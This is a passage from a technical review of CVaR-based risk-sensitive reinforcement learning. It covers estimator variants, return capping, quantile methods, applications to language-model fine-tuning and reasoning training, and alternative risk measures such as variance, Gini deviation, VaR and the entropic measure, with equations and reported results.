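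Unlike the standard estimator, CeSoR requires the designer to control the training conditions and know their original probabilities. This doesn't always require a simulator. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of collecting more driving data at risky times of day. But the designer has to know which conditions to vary, and the sampler can't make a hazard more common if it isn't one of those conditions.

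### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A driver on an empty road can usually behave as if only the average mattered. Luo and colleagues build this idea into the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\pi_n(a \mid s)$$

Here π_n is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each state. In the maze, the cautious path differs from the direct one mainly at the start, and from then on the risk-neutral actions also work for the cautious path. After training, w was high only around the start.

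The risk-neutral policy can learn from every stored episode. Luo and colleagues trained it with implicit Q-learning, a method designed for recorded data. This policy also leads the agent towards the goal early in training, which makes a tail barrier less likely. However, π′ and w still learn only from the worst α fraction of episodes, so the mixture helps more with tail barriers than with noise.

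In simulated robot tasks at α = 0.2, the running robot and the four-legged robot both learned to move away from the noisy region when trained with the mixture, but not when trained with the standard method. In Lunar Lander, where landing on the right adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, the mixture matched the average return of risk-neutral training and landed on the left more often. The maze test was easier because Luo and colleagues supplied the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance.

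Supplying a trained risk-neutral policy worked less well with neural networks. When they trained the risk-neutral part of the Lunar Lander policy for 3,000 episodes and then froze it, the mixture learned a worse policy. They suggest that the frozen network had mostly seen states along the route it usually took, and chose poor actions elsewhere.

### Predicting which episodes will end in the tail

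Two episodes may be identical for 30 steps and then differ only by luck. The standard estimator gives those 30 steps full weight if the episode ends in the tail and none if it doesn't. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, Kim and Min (2024) instead weight each reward by the probability that the episode will end in the tail, judged just after the agent receives that reward.

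With q for VaR and Q_t for this probability after step t, the objective for continuous returns becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}_{\{R \le q\}}\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q_t\,r_t\Big]$$

The second step holds because r_t is already known at that point, so averaging over the possible futures replaces the indicator with its probability. If half the episodes with the same first 30 steps end in the tail, each gets a weight of 0.5 on its 30th reward. If the policy depends only on the current state, Q_t depends only on the time, the state and the distance to the threshold. A separate model can learn to predict Q_t from all the episodes.

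Kim and Min tested the method on a version of blackjack at α = 0.1. The player draws random numbers between 0 and 4 and earns their sum, minus a penalty of about 30 if the total passes 21. The policy's one parameter sets roughly the total at which the player stops. Its best value is a little above 16 for the mean and about 14.2 for CVaR. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimate.

| Stopping point | Standard CVaR gradient | With predicted weights |
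|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean | 96.9 | 33.7 |
| Best for CVaR | 24.7 | 6.7 |

At these points, the standard method would need about three or four times as many episodes for the same precision, and the new method reached 14.2 faster.

The policy affects the weights Q_t as well as the rewards, so an update that treats the weights as fixed misses part of the gradient. In a one-step task, Q_t is 1 or 0, and such an update is the CVaR policy gradient without its baseline and can have the wrong sign. Kim and Min include correction terms with adjustable multipliers, but they set the multipliers to 0.3 in blackjack and to zero in a later test. In the one-step case, the right multiplier is the VaR of the cost, so a fixed constant gives the exact gradient only if it happens to equal that VaR. Kim and Min do not prove a convergence rate or guarantee that the method reaches the best policy.

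### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but count any return above a cap C as C. The agent then maximises an ordinary mean, E[min(R, C)].

If C is the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy π\*, any policy π that maximises this capped mean is also CVaR-optimal. The proof is short with Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula. The capped return equals C − (C − R)₊, so the policy with the highest capped mean also has the lowest expected shortfall below C. Therefore

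$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)\ \ge\ C - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-R)_+\big]\ \ge\ C - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(C-R)_+\big]\ =\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)$$

The first inequality holds because CVaR is the maximum over all thresholds and C is one of them. The second holds because π has the lowest expected shortfall. The final equality holds because VaR is the best threshold for π\*. No policy has a higher CVaR than π\*, so the CVaR of π must equal that of π\*. Mead and colleagues prove the same result by splitting the integral over quantiles at α, and Luo and Delage point out the link with the threshold formula.

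To give the agent feedback before the end of an episode, they divide the capped return among its steps. With R_t for the total reward up to step t, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \min(R_t, C) - \min(R_{t-1}, C)$$

With a cap of 10, rewards of 8, 5 and −6 become 8, 2 and −3. Without discounting, this is the same reward that Muni and colleagues later used to fix value iteration, and the state must again include the total reward so far.

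C is hard to choose because it depends on a policy that nobody has found yet. Take the earlier bold and cautious policies at α = 0.2, where the cautious one has the better CVaR and a VaR of 3. A cap of 3 ranks them correctly, with capped means of 2.9 for the cautious policy and −2.6 for the bold one. With any cap above 14, the bold policy scores higher because the objective is close to the plain mean. If the cap is too low, policies that differ in the tail get the same score. With a cap of 2, for example, the cautious policy ties with one that always returns 2.

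After each update, Mead and colleagues therefore move the cap part of the way towards the VaR of the latest batch, but never below a fixed minimum. Without a minimum, a poor early policy could set the cap so low that nearly every episode reached it, and the gradient would vanish again. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the CVaR of the best policy, which can't exceed that policy's VaR. They often used a value slightly above the CVaR of doing nothing.

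The theoretically correct cap was not always the best one for learning. A minimum cap equal to the optimal policy's VaR worked best in the betting game and the road-navigation task. It worked worst in both mazes, where agents tended to settle on the short path. A lower cap made the agent indifferent to the length of its route at first, so it explored enough to find the long path. The proof shows which policy is best under a given cap, but it does not guarantee that training will find that policy.

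### Adding a quantile term

CVaR is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α, so the objective can include it twice without changing:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big]$$

Luo and Delage estimate the first term with the standard CVaR gradient and the second with a method that learns from every step of every episode. This method relies on VaR's Bellman equation over risk levels, which does not have the flaw in CVaR's Bellman equation.

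Let v(s, β) be the estimated β-quantile of the return from state s. For an action that leads to reward r and next state s′, the method calculates the score

$$A = \beta - P\big(r + \gamma\,v(s',u) < v(s,\beta)\big)$$

where u is a random level between 0 and 1. A positive score makes the action more likely. At β = 0.05, an action scores 0.03 if only 2% of the predicted returns fall below the current quantile, and −0.05 if 10% do. The method draws β between 0 and α at the start of each episode and then updates it from the rewards, using the same arithmetic as Bäuerle and Ott's remaining threshold. Good episodes can now affect the policy directly.

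The objective is still CVaR, so it is flat behind a tail barrier, and the exact gradient of either term would be zero there. Any escape must come from how the method estimates the quantile term. Escape may be possible because the network builds each quantile by adding a positive amount to the one below, so the estimated quantiles never tie exactly. The update is also not an exact gradient. Luo and Delage prove that the best VaR policy, if it depends only on the current state, is the best response to its own quantile estimates. Whether training reaches that policy from other starting points remains open. Reducing ω to zero late in training restores the convergence properties of the standard method.

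### Head-to-head results

The table compares the methods on tasks where researchers tested more than one of them. Luo and Delage averaged ten runs per method and reported the results as curves, so the entries describe behaviour.

| Task | α | Standard CVaR gradient | Mixture | Predicted weights | Return capping | Quantile term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze (Mead and colleagues) | 0.05 | Never learned to reach the goal | | | Long path in all 6 runs | |
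| Lunar Lander, bonus on the right (Mead and colleagues) | 0.2 | No successful policy | Became risk-neutral | | Landed well on the left | |
| Grid maze (Luo and Delage) | 0.1 | Failed | | Improved, then failed | High return, but not always the long path | Long path |
| Lunar Lander (Luo and Delage) | 0.2 | Slow | Slightly better than standard | Failed | High return, but less cautious | Landed on the left almost always |
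| Pendulum (Luo and Delage) | 0.2 | Slow but cautious | Faster than standard | High return, but less cautious | High return, but less cautious | High return and cautious |

The quantile term has the best results in this table, but they come only from the experiments that introduced it. Those experiments used batches of 20 episodes, so the standard method learned from two tail episodes per batch at α = 0.1 and four at α = 0.2. For the maze, Luo and Delage set the cap in return capping to the optimal policy's VaR, which is the theoretically correct choice but had worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes.

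Mead and colleagues' test of the mixture has a similar weakness. They combined an already trained risk-neutral policy with a learned cautious one, a set-up that Luo and colleagues had found to work poorly in Lunar Lander. They also changed the task so that landing on the right earned a random extra reward with a mean of 70 but a CVaR of about −70 at α = 0.2. As a result, the risk-neutral and cautious policies favor different landing spots. The failure shows that the mixture can go wrong when the two policies differ in this way, but not how much the pre-trained policy contributed.

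Mead and colleagues also had to adjust return capping for that task, because a minimum cap based on a do-nothing policy did not work consistently. They instead used the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to learn. In the road-navigation task, capping did about as well as their PPO version of the CVaR gradient once they excluded two of the PPO version's eight runs, which had never learned to reach the goal. In their grid maze at α = 0.2, both methods found the long path, and capping needed about half as many steps to learn it. In the betting game, also at α = 0.2, the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing, while capping found a policy with a clearly better CVaR.

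Only one of these comparisons includes CeSoR. Luo and colleagues tested it in the driving game at α = 0.05, with batches of 80 episodes and ten runs. CeSoR learned fastest and had the best CVaR, the mixture was slightly behind, and the standard method was worst. Combining the two did better than the mixture alone, but the results were similar to those of CeSoR alone.

### Results outside small simulations

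Kim and Min's trading experiment is the only test with real-world data. Their program traded a pair of stocks every ten minutes, using 990 days of prices from 2015 to 2018. It trained on the first 330 days and then retrained every other day on the previous ten days. The version with predicted weights earned the highest cumulative return. However, the test provides little evidence about the tail, because the objective was the mean plus only 0.1 times the CVaR at α = 0.2, and the reported result was the total return. At that α, ten days of data also contain only two tail days.

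The evidence from simulated robots has become less certain. Luo and Delage left out the running robot and the four-legged one, both of which Luo had used in the 2024 work on mixtures. They had noticed that an agent could get a high return while wandering near its starting point, which made it hard to tell what counted as cautious behaviour. They describe designing tasks with a clear and realistic risk-averse goal as a research problem in itself. In the tasks they kept, the risk is random noise added to the reward in one region, so an agent can avoid it by staying out of that region. None of these experiments tests the harder problem of a robot that has to balance speed against the chance of a fall.

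There is also little evidence for the later methods at small tail levels. Mixtures, predicted weights, return capping and the quantile term have results only for α between 0.05 and 0.2, while CeSoR has results at 0.01. Those four methods use more of the batch but do not change how often rare hazards occur. In the driving game, about 3.9% of episodes include an emergency stop, so a batch of 20 has a 45% chance of containing none. CeSoR can make these stops more common during training, while the other methods need larger batches or more updates to sample as many.

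## 2024 to 2026: CVaR in training language models

Starting in 2024, researchers also applied CVaR to language models, where an episode is one answer and the return is a single score for it. The definition of CVaR stays the same, but the designer has to decide whether the worst outcomes are the worst prompts, the worst answers to each prompt, or both.

### One score per answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the answer ends, when a scorer rates it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics and code, the scorer is often a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Most methods also subtract a penalty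 for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

The environment is deterministic because each new token is appended to the text. The only randomness comes from which prompt arrives and which tokens the model samples. The worst α fraction of outcomes can therefore include hard or hostile prompts, unlucky answers to prompts the model usually handles well, and answers that the scorer scores incorrectly.

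A model that gave the highest-scoring answer to every prompt would maximise both the mean and CVaR at every tail level. The two objectives conflict only because of the drift penalty, the model's limited capacity or incomplete training, so in practice CVaR determines where the training effort goes.

### Worst prompts or worst answers

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the ordinary objective as an average over problems of an average over answers. For the mean, this nesting makes no difference. For CVaR there are at least two versions, with X for the prompt and Y for the answer:

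$$\text{pooled:}\ \ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R(X,Y)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{per prompt:}\ \ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R(X,Y)\mid X\big)\big]$$

Suppose nine prompts in ten are ordinary, and the model's answers to them score 8 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The remaining prompts are hostile, and the answers to them always score −4. At α = 0.1, the pooled tail consists entirely of answers to hostile prompts, so the pooled CVaR is −4. The per-prompt CVaR is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−4) = −2.2. If every answer to an ordinary prompt scored 8, the per-prompt CVaR would rise to 6.8 and the pooled CVaR would stay at −4. Raising the hostile score by one point would add 1 to the pooled CVaR but only 0.1 to the per-prompt CVaR.

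The pooled tail also depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in 100 were hostile, nine tenths of the tail would be lapses on ordinary prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a tail by the model, the performance metric and the distribution of prompts.

### Toxic comments and film reviews

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a 2024 conference) trains models to continue a film review with positive sentiment or an online comment without toxicity. Each batch has one answer per prompt, and the algorithm keeps the answers with the lowest returns, so it pools the tail across prompts. As in CeSoR, the share it keeps falls gradually to α. The paper tests α from 0.2 to 0.4.

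The table gives average scores on the worst prompts, and higher scores are better. The GPT-2 results for both kinds of reinforcement learning are averages over three runs, and the GPT-J results come from one run.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
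| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Chaudhary and colleagues picked the worst prompts by scoring the text of the prompt, not the answer. The table therefore shows a better average on hostile prompts, which is not quite the same as a better CVaR. They report that the risk-averse models also did better over all prompts. These models seemed less fluent, though. On film reviews, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

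The update differs from the exact CVaR gradient because it runs PPO on the selected answers, and PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the return where the CVaR formula subtracts VaR. This does no harm if whether an answer falls in the tail depends only on the prompt, because the method then amounts to ordinary training on hard prompts. It can matter when falling in the tail depends on chance in sampling the answer.

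### One model for many tail levels

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the level of caution after training. They define the tail separately for each prompt and describe the objective of Chaudhary and colleagues the same way, although Chaudhary's algorithm ranks answers to different prompts together. At α = 0.1, only one of ten answers to a prompt falls in the tail, so a second network learns the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula as a function of the prompt and α.

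The main experiments used a very small model (70 million parameters), trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table compares it with models trained using the earlier risk-averse method, each at a single level.

| Training level | Harmlessness, CVaR at 0.2 | Harmlessness, CVaR at 0.8 | Sentiment, CVaR at 0.2 | Sentiment, CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
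| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| All five, with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On harmlessness, training at a CVaR level of 0.1 gave a better result than training at 0.9, even when tested at 0.8, the test level closest to a plain average. The more cautious training therefore did not visibly worsen the broader average. On sentiment, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowered the CVaR at 0.8 by 0.10, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 0.25.

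### CVaR as a limit on harm

If only harm is scored, a model can meet any risk limit by declining to answer, as *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes. An agent in the Guarded Maze can similarly avoid the guard by wandering. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, addresses this by maximising a helpfulness score while limiting the average of a separate harm score.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced that average with weighted quantiles, where the weights determine which quantiles count. Their method requires the harm scores to improve on those of a reference model. The tail is pooled over prompts and answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model using seven sets of weights, including CVaR's.

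The harm scorer rated 97% of the CVaR model's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before reinforcement learning. But the CVaR model's average harm was higher than Safe RLHF's by more than four times the standard deviation across three runs, and its answers less often received the higher helpfulness score. This is expected, because CVaR gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail. With weights that rise exponentially towards the worst outcomes, 96% of answers were safe, and helpfulness and average harm were about the same as under Safe RLHF.

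### Risk at every token

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies nested CVaR to a method that learns directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It treats drift from the reference model as the risk and takes the tail over the possible next tokens at each position, not over prompts or complete answers. With a risk parameter between 0.95 and 0.99, the models drifted less on film reviews and distinguished preferred from rejected answers at least as accurately as an earlier token-level method.

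In a test of general answer quality, the better of the two new versions won 55.7% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model, after a correction for length. Two versions of the earlier method won 52.2% and 53.0%. The trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the results may reflect a weak automatic judge more than good answers.

Preference data also carry limited information about nested CVaR. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with different nested CVaRs but the same distribution of total reward, and therefore the same human preferences.

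### Harms too rare for the batch

The tail levels in these experiments are high for a safety problem. At α = 0.2, CVaR multiplies the probability of a rare harmful answer by at most 5, and a batch will seldom contain an answer that occurs once in a million attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of such rare answers by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does something similar during training, with a learned sampler that finds low-scoring answers more often.

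Importance sampling suits language models well. The model gives the exact probability of any answer, so the correction doesn't need the simulator that Tamar and colleagues' version required.

### When the scorer is wrong

A learned score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, so selecting the lowest scores also tends to select negative errors. Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The lowest-scoring 5% of answers then average 4.6 points below the mean, and error accounts for 0.9 of those points. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 1 and the errors stay the same, error accounts for half of the shortfall.

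The opposite mistake, where the scorer rates a harmful answer as good, may be worse, because that answer then lies outside the tail and gets no weight, however low α is. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* addresses this problem by calibrating machine scores against human ratings, so that the limit applies to harm as people judge it.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the score as uncertain. If the scorer's estimate has mean μ and variance σ², the cautious reward is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty. This lowers the reward for answers with uncertain scores, including scores that may be too high. CVaR over answers does not make this correction, because it treats every score as accurate.

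Evaluations with independent judges have given mixed support to the reported gains. When Liu and colleagues had a separate language model rate safety, it ranked their method and its rivals in much the same order as the original scorers. Chittepu and colleagues used a separate judge on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. Their CVaR model clearly beat the model before reinforcement learning, but against Safe RLHF it won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Either the change of judge or the unfamiliar prompts could explain the smaller advantage.

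### When every score is 0 or 1

A checking program avoids the errors of a learned scorer but, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, reduces the feedback to two values. If the model fails with probability f, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{f}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The pooled version therefore has a tail barrier until the overall failure rate drops below α. After that, it rises linearly with the success rate, so it never reverses the mean's ranking of two models.

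The per-prompt version is worse for learning hard material. At α = 0.2, a question the model answers correctly half the time contributes nothing to the objective, while one it answers correctly 90% of the time contributes 0.5. Training would therefore improve accuracy only on questions the model already answers correctly more than 80% of the time.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, avoided this problem by scoring questions in bundles of five. If the model has an even chance on each question, the worst 20% of bundles have scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the model can learn from differences within the tail. Their objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundles, ordinary weight to the next 60% and none to the best 20%, which makes it a weighted sum of CVaR at 0.2 and at 0.8. The cutoffs are running estimates across batches, so the tail covers both hard questions and unlucky answers.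 A drawback is that a correct answer in a poor bundle gets the same weight as the wrong answers around it.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics tests, compared with 40.4% for GRPO, a standard method that maximises the mean, and 43.9% for the best rival. On the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, its lead over that rival was only one or two problems. On an easier pair of tests, the method averaged 68.3% with bundles of five and 65.8% without bundles, which is below GRPO's 66.6%.

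Other methods define the tail by question. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more weight to groups of prompts the model does badly on. In a small test, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) compares each answer with a quantile of the scores for the same question. That quantile is 0 or 1, so the method reinforces correct answers to hard questions and discourages wrong answers to easy ones.

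### Seeking risk in order to explore

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite, risk-seeking approach in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They argue that a language model starts training with most of its probability on a few familiar solutions, and that maximising the mean reward reinforces these before the model finds better ones. In a test with 100 possible actions, they started the policy near an action with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training left the policy there, while sufficiently risk-seeking training led it to the action with a reward of 1.

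Their objective is the exponential measure of Howard and Matheson with its sign set to favour high scores. For each prompt it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta > 0$$

where β now sets the appetite for risk. With scores of 0 and 1, the benefit of a small rise in a question's success rate, relative to the mean objective, is as follows:

| Current success rate | Mean | Per-prompt CVaR, α = 0.2 | Risk-seeking, β = 2 |
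|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 0.47 |

Seeking risk over the answers to each question thus directs effort to the hardest questions, as caution over questions is meant to do. Ren and colleagues tested a risk-seeking version of their own objective that instead favoured high-scoring bundles, which tend to contain easier questions. This helps explain why it did worse than the cautious version, scoring 54% on one test against 56%.

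With β = 2, Jiang and colleagues improved on GRPO mainly when the model had several attempts. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 45.3% to 48.3%, and single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.6% to 28.6%. For a smaller model, the 32-attempt figure rose from 37.5% to 42.0%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 21%. The larger model began to solve some questions it had always failed under GRPO, but it also occasionally missed questions it had always answered correctly.

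Related objectives involve a similar tradeoff. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) trains models to maximize the reward of the best of K answers and finds that raising K from 2 to 4 improves results over 256 attempts but lowers single-attempt accuracy. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each reward level by the inverse of the probability of reaching it, so a level the model reaches once in 100 answers counts ten times as much as one it reaches once in ten.

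Favouring the highest scores is safer with a reliable checker than with a learned scorer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes how training can raise the learned score while true quality falls. In simulations, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. True quality kept rising with the number of samples when the scorer's errors were normally distributed, but heavy-tailed errors could cancel the gain because the selected samples were increasingly those with the largest errors.

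## Rival objectives, 2022 to 2026

The exponential measure that Jiang and colleagues used to encourage exploration is one of several alternatives to CVaR. Researchers developed better algorithms for most of them after 2022. A designer can compare them by whether dynamic programming works, whether sampled episodes give a simple gradient, how much weight they give to rare extremes, and whether a person can understand the parameter.

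### Variance and Gini deviation

A mean-variance agent maximises E[R] − λVar(R), where λ sets how heavily variance is penalised. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* reports that this objective is still preferred in manufacturing and process control, because it has one parameter and engineers already think in terms of process variability.

Variance is awkward to optimise. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is known. The gradient contains the mean return multiplied by its own gradient, so an unbiased estimate needs two separate batches of episodes. Variance also depends on the units of reward. In the earlier example, where each policy has ten equally likely returns, the cautious policy scores higher than the bold one once λ exceeds 0.0041. If the designer multiplies every reward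 by 10, that threshold falls to 0.00041.

Some methods penalise the variance of single rewards instead, but this can penalise the agent for reaching the goal. In a maze where an ordinary step loses 1 point, one such method with λ = 0.2 initially turned a goal reward of 20 into −60.7 and a goal reward of 40 into −281.5. In the second case, the agent did better by staying away from the goal.

Luo, Liu and colleagues replaced variance with Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent returns of the same policy:

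$$D(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|R_1 - R_2| = \int_0^1 (2u - 1)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

Doubling every reward doubles both the mean and D, so the choice of policy no longer depends on the units. The cautious policy scores higher when λ exceeds 0.16.

The integral also shows that maximising E[R] − λD(R) gives the quantile at level u a weight of 1 + λ − 2λu. For λ up to 1, these weights are never negative and fall steadily, so the objective is a spectral risk measure, like CVaR. The largest weight is then at most 2, compared with 20 for CVaR at α = 0.05, so rare catastrophes have little effect on the objective. With λ = 1.2, the value used in the maze, the best 8% of returns have negative weights, so improving them lowers the objective.

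The gradient needs only sorted returns and uses almost every episode. For a batch with the bold policy's ten returns, the weights before multiplying by λ are −30.4 for the worst episode, −6.4 for the second-worst, between 1.6 and 4.0 for the next seven, and zero for the best. On the same batch, the CVaR estimator at α = 0.2 would use only the worst episode.

Luo, Liu and colleagues tested their Gini deviation method against variance methods but not against CVaR. Their maze had a risky square with rewards of −15, −1 and 13, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. When the goal reward was raised from 20 to 40, the variance methods did worse, even though the variance of the safe path remained zero. The Gini method found the safe path in both cases. The noise on the risky square is symmetric around the reward of an ordinary step, so variance, Gini deviation and CVaR at a low tail level all favour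 avoiding it, and the test can show only which method learns more easily, not which objective is better.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) comes closest to a comparison with CVaR. It tested nine measures of spread, and Gini deviation and CVaR deviation were among those that performed consistently. CVaR deviation is the mean minus CVaR, so subtracting λ times it from the mean gives (1 − λ)E[R] + λCVaR, which is the familiar mixture of mean and CVaR when λ is between 0 and 1.

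### Q-learning for VaR

VaR has a correct dynamic programme over risk levels, but the version available in 2023 required known transition probabilities and a constrained optimisation at every update. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, found a simpler equation:

$$V(s,\alpha) = \max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big(r + \gamma\,V(s', U)\big)$$

Here U is a random level, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the next state.

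The two-state example where CVaR's decomposition fails shows how the equation works. State 1 offers a choice between a sure payment of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays 100. The best value there is 0 for levels below 0.4, from the sure payment, and 100 for levels above 0.4, from the gamble. State 2 is equally likely and always pays 10. Drawing the state and the level at random therefore gives 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The 30% quantile of this mixture is 10, the same as the 30% quantile from choosing the gamble in state 1.

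Each quantile of this distribution is the best that some policy can reach, but no single policy reaches them all. The distribution is therefore enough for optimizing VaR, which is a single quantile, but not CVaR, which is an average of quantiles from the same policy.

To choose an action, the agent tracks the amount it still needs and picks the lowest level whose value is at least that amount. In state 1 it still needs 10, so it uses level 0.4 and gambles. The learning algorithm stores values on a grid of levels and adjusts them after each observed step, much as quantile regression does. Hau and colleagues smoothed the usual loss function because a discrete return can have many valid quantiles, and they proved that the values converge.

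They trained policies for several objectives on seven small problems and scored each policy by its 25% quantile over 10,000 episodes:

| Task | VaR | CVaR | EVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −9.11 | −9.72 | −9.72 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 232.31 | 234.98 | 234.60 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 956.57 | 957.45 | 957.45 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −4.12 | −2.95 | −2.95 |
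| Population control | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 |
| River swim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 2.82 | 3.14 |

The VaR policy beat the CVaR policy on five tasks and tied on two. But the policies were scored by VaR, and the CVaR policies came from the flawed 2015 risk-level method. The results confirm that the new algorithm optimises VaR, but they give little reason to prefer VaR as an objective.

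The two-state example shows VaR's weakness. At α = 0.3, VaR favours the gamble because the 20% chance of losing 50 lies entirely below the cutoff. The gamble's CVaR at the same level is −30, compared with 0 for the sure payment.

### The entropic measure and EVaR

The entropic risk measure is the cautious form of Howard and Matheson's exponential objective, expressed in the same units as the return:

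$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta > 0$$

A larger β means more caution. Without discounting, the agent doesn't need to remember past rewards, and its Bellman equation is almost ordinary:

$$W(s) = \min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta r}\,W(s')\big]$$

Here W(s) is the lowest expected value of e^(−βR) for the rest of the episode, and it equals 1 when the episode ends.

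Discounting complicates this because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, which has the same effect as lowering β to βγᵗ. The best action can therefore depend on the time as well as the state. *RASR* (2022) derived the first exact dynamic programme for this case. An alternative is to reapply the measure with the same β at every step, as nested CVaR does with α. This is a different objective, and it has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this version.

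Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, removed the discount and assumed instead that every policy eventually ends the episode. If the optimal value is finite, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and a linear programme can find it. Earlier work on undiscounted exponential objectives required all rewards to have the same sign, but theirs allows both positive and negative rewards.

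They also show that discounting and random termination are no longer interchangeable. For example, if a task loses 0.2 at every step, never ends and has a discount factor of 0.9, its return is exactly −2, so its entropic value is −2 for any β. If the same task is undiscounted and continues with probability 0.9 after each step, its mean return is still −2, but its length is random. Its entropic value is then −2.91 at β = 0.3 and minus infinity once β reaches about 0.53, because very long episodes dominate the average.

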